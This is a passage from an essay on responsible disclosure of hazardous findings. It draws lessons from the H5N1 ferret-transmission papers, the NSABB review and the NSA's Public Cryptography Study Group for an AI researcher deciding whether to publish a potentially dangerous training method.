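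Other countries supply flu virus samples under an international agreement and expect a share of the benefits from the research. The Congressional Research Service noted that some might see restricted results as a breach of that bargain and stop sending samples. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together a small group of experts, mostly from public health and flu research. According to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), they preferred full publication and recognised that an access scheme would be difficult to set up and regulate quickly.

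The government could have started sooner. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported that the security scholar John Steinbruner and his colleagues had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that such a system would be needed. By the time officials began, two papers were already finished and two journals were waiting.

#### How the board reversed itself

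At the March meeting, the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides.

The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do serious harm soon, because neither seemed to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Fouchier had clarified that his altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the ferrets' airways. The majority also expected publication to help health officials look for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and feared that secrecy would damage international cooperation. The minority believed that Fouchier's virus was probably as dangerous as the natural one and that his paper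 could enable misuse soon. They also doubted that surveillance was good enough for the results to be much use.

Members had no working access scheme to recommend, which influenced the vote, though accounts of what they heard about such a scheme differ. Michael Imperiale, who served on the board, told GBH that officials ruled out sharing with only some people, which seemed to leave a choice between full publication and none. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) describes the scheme as not yet identified but still being explored. Both the majority and the minority wanted the government to create one for future cases.

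Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that NIH staff had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they got, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*. NIH rejected the charge, replying that he had misunderstood some of the facts and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012). Whoever was right, NIH had paid for the research and organised the review, so it could not easily prove that it was neutral.

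*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. Fouchier's took longer because the Dutch government still required an export licence, which he applied for while disputing that he needed one. *Nature*'s editors later said they would not consider redacting papers or limiting access to them in future.

#### Lessons for a private review

The December vote shows that unanimity can be weak evidence, because all 23 members had relied on the same two manuscripts, and anything unclear or missing there could mislead all of them at once. If each member had instead had an independent 16 percent chance of being wrong, as in the earlier calculations, the chance that all of them were wrong would have been less than one in a billion billion. The first vote was not necessarily a mistake, since the members later judged revised papers with new evidence.

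Secrecy also made the review harder to run well. Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, described leaks, some of them inaccurate, and commentary by people who had not read the papers. Board members could not correct the errors without breaking their promise of confidentiality. A small private panel is less likely to face this problem because few outsiders know it exists. If rumours do start, its members will have the same problem, so they should agree beforehand on what they may say.

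The comparison with AI is weakest on who needs the details. Health officials in many countries would have needed to know which changes in the virus to look for, so a useful access scheme had to be large and international. A researcher sharing the training trick needs only a few reviewers and can choose them without a government system. IBBIS has since built a scheme for sharing sensitive details with strangers, though for a different biological hazard. However, the trick is easier to misuse, because an AI company already has everything it needs to use it, whereas someone who wanted to misuse the flu papers would still have needed a laboratory and considerable skill.

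Export law could still matter to AI authors, because it covers information on controlled technologies as well as physical goods. In the United States, telling a foreign national about a controlled technology can count as an export even if it happens in an American office. These rules cover only listed technologies, so an author who plans to send a technical method to a reviewer abroad should check whether it is listed, since a promise of confidentiality may remove the exemption for open research.

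The US government responded to the affair partly by considering whether results could be shared before it funded the research. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a 2013 policy that required certain H5N1 experiments to meet seven conditions to receive funding, including that the researchers expected to share the results widely. This avoids the need for an access scheme by withholding funding from work that would require one. AI researchers can also ask whether they could publish a project's results before starting it, but that doesn't help someone who finds a training trick by accident.

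### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own. In the 1970s, university researchers began to make major advances in cryptography, a field the NSA had long dominated. The agency feared that their papers would help foreign governments adopt codes it could not break, or would reveal weaknesses in American ones.

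*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the first attempts to restrain the researchers went badly. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote from his home address to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that papers at a coming symposium might break export law. The institute went ahead, although faculty advisers presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would support them legally. The agency's director later denied trying to suppress the research and cited a Senate committee's finding that the employee had acted on his own. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) notes that the Stanford papers at issue involved Martin Hellman and concerned public-key cryptography. Signal now protects messages with methods from the same line of research.

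In 1978 the US patent office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, to keep his own encryption device secret. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described it to anyone but federal agents. The office gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. It withdrew the order in June after public protests.

#### The voluntary scheme

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They considered requiring authors to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA but rejected the idea, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers would be more willing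 to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

Under the plan they recommended, authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal would have to do what the agency or the committee asked.

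Davida was the only member of the group to reject the plan. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be the first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It thought two of them affected national security, and everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome of both cases. Wallerstein did not describe the two papers, say what their authors changed, or count the authors who chose not to take part. Cooperation seems to have been substantial, since the whole field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, but people with the most to hide from the NSA may have been the least likely to send it their work.

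The NSA was still uneasy. It disliked the precedent and worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would reach a journal before anyone at the agency had understood it. Experience with 46 papers could not rule this out, because a scheme that works well for routine papers can still fail on a blockbuster. The training trick would be the equivalent breakthrough in AI.

#### What made cryptography easier

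The scheme shows that researchers will accept confidential review voluntarily, at least when the reviewer answers quickly, objects rarely and leaves the final decision to them. Earlier secrecy orders had none of these features and mostly led to protests. Researchers with an AI finding can offer reviewers a larger role, such as a vote, but a reviewer who tries to take over the decision will probably discourage researchers from submitting findings.

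Some of the scheme's success came from unusual conditions. Wallerstein pointed out that only a few dozen people worked in the field, most of whom knew one another, and that the NSA had the technical skill to judge their papers. AI research has far more authors. Leading AI companies have the skill to judge a new training method, but they are also the organisations most likely to use it.

The NSA also had a conflict of interest. Its job included breaking codes, so it could benefit if other people's encryption stayed weak. Businesses needed strong encryption to prevent fraud, and Wallerstein recognised that too much secrecy could harm national security by leaving them exposed. A broader National Academy of Sciences review in 1982 concluded that security through secrecy would discourage research and eventually weaken the country. A reviewer with a stake in the outcome has a conflict like the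 NSA's, so an AI author should not let one such reviewer alone decide whether a finding stays secret.

The confidential review would also need to finish before a paper is shared more widely. Authors sent their papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time, so the journal's referees could read a dangerous result before the agency had objected. That was tolerable when journals took months to print a paper, but an AI researcher can post one online in minutes.

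### Which facts should tip the choice

Few findings need secrecy, even in fields where people have good reason to look for danger. When NIH reviewed 785 projects on especially dangerous pathogens and toxins under a 2012 policy, it classed only 10 (about 1.3 percent) as research of concern. The NSA objected to about 4 percent of the papers it saw. These figures make Millidge's complaint about false alarms plausible, though neither measures how often AI findings are dangerous.

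Suppose 20 of every 1,000 findings are truly dangerous, and an author misjudges any finding 16 percent of the time. The author will correctly worry about 17 of the dangerous findings and wrongly worry about 157 of the 980 safe ones, so about one worry in ten is justified. If a panel of five votes on the same findings, with the 3 percent error rate calculated earlier, it will correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag 29, so nearly four in ten of its warnings are justified. Confidential review can therefore serve openness as well as secrecy, because it lets authors publish many safe findings they would otherwise keep to themselves.

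These are averages, and the facts of a particular case can greatly change the odds. The two historical cases and the forum debates suggest which facts matter most.

| Question about the finding | Answer that favours publishing | Answer that favours holding it back for now |
|---|---|---|
| How good is the evidence that it works? | It is one untested idea among many | Experiments show a large effect |
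| Who else is close to finding it? | Several groups are working on the same problem | Nobody else seems to have noticed the problem |
| Who has to know about it for it to do good? | Many people in many places | One developer or a few specialists |
| What else would someone need to misuse it? | Rare skills, equipment or years of work | Little beyond the finding itself |
| Would a warning help people protect themselves? | Yes, and they can act quickly | No, or they need time to prepare a defence |
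| Can the author share it safely with a few people? | No workable arrangement exists | Reviewers, terms and an end date are in place |

An author should weigh the answers in each column, not just count them. The NSABB draft lists four features that would justify restricting flu research: potential for substantial harm, the prospect of that harm in the near term, a lack of countermeasures, and ease of misuse. Under the draft, one feature can be enough if it is serious, so a finding that could lead to mass deaths may deserve restriction even if the danger is years away.

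The closer others are to the same finding, the less time secrecy can gain. It could probably have gained very little for chain-of-thought prompting, while nobody seems to have been close behind Shannon. One participant in the discussion of Millidge's essay suggested asking whether silence would delay capabilities by more months than it would delay alignment. Almost any disruption to safety research is too much if competitors will find the same trick next month anyway, but a six-month review is a small delay if they are likely to need five years.

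The answers for the training trick mostly favour holding it back. A company could use it within days, a warning would not help the public defend itself, and only a few people need to see it to test it. The main uncertainty is whether the effect is real, so the first reviewer should check that before anything else. If it isn't real, the researcher can publish the mistake as a warning to others. If it is, the researcher should try to find out who else is close to discovering it before showing anyone the code.

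The answer to the question about safe sharing can override the answers to all the others, as it did for the flu papers. A researcher who can't find suitable reviewers can only publish or stay silent, and has to choose with much less information. It is therefore worth finding one or two willing reviewers and agreeing on terms before there is anything dangerous to show them.
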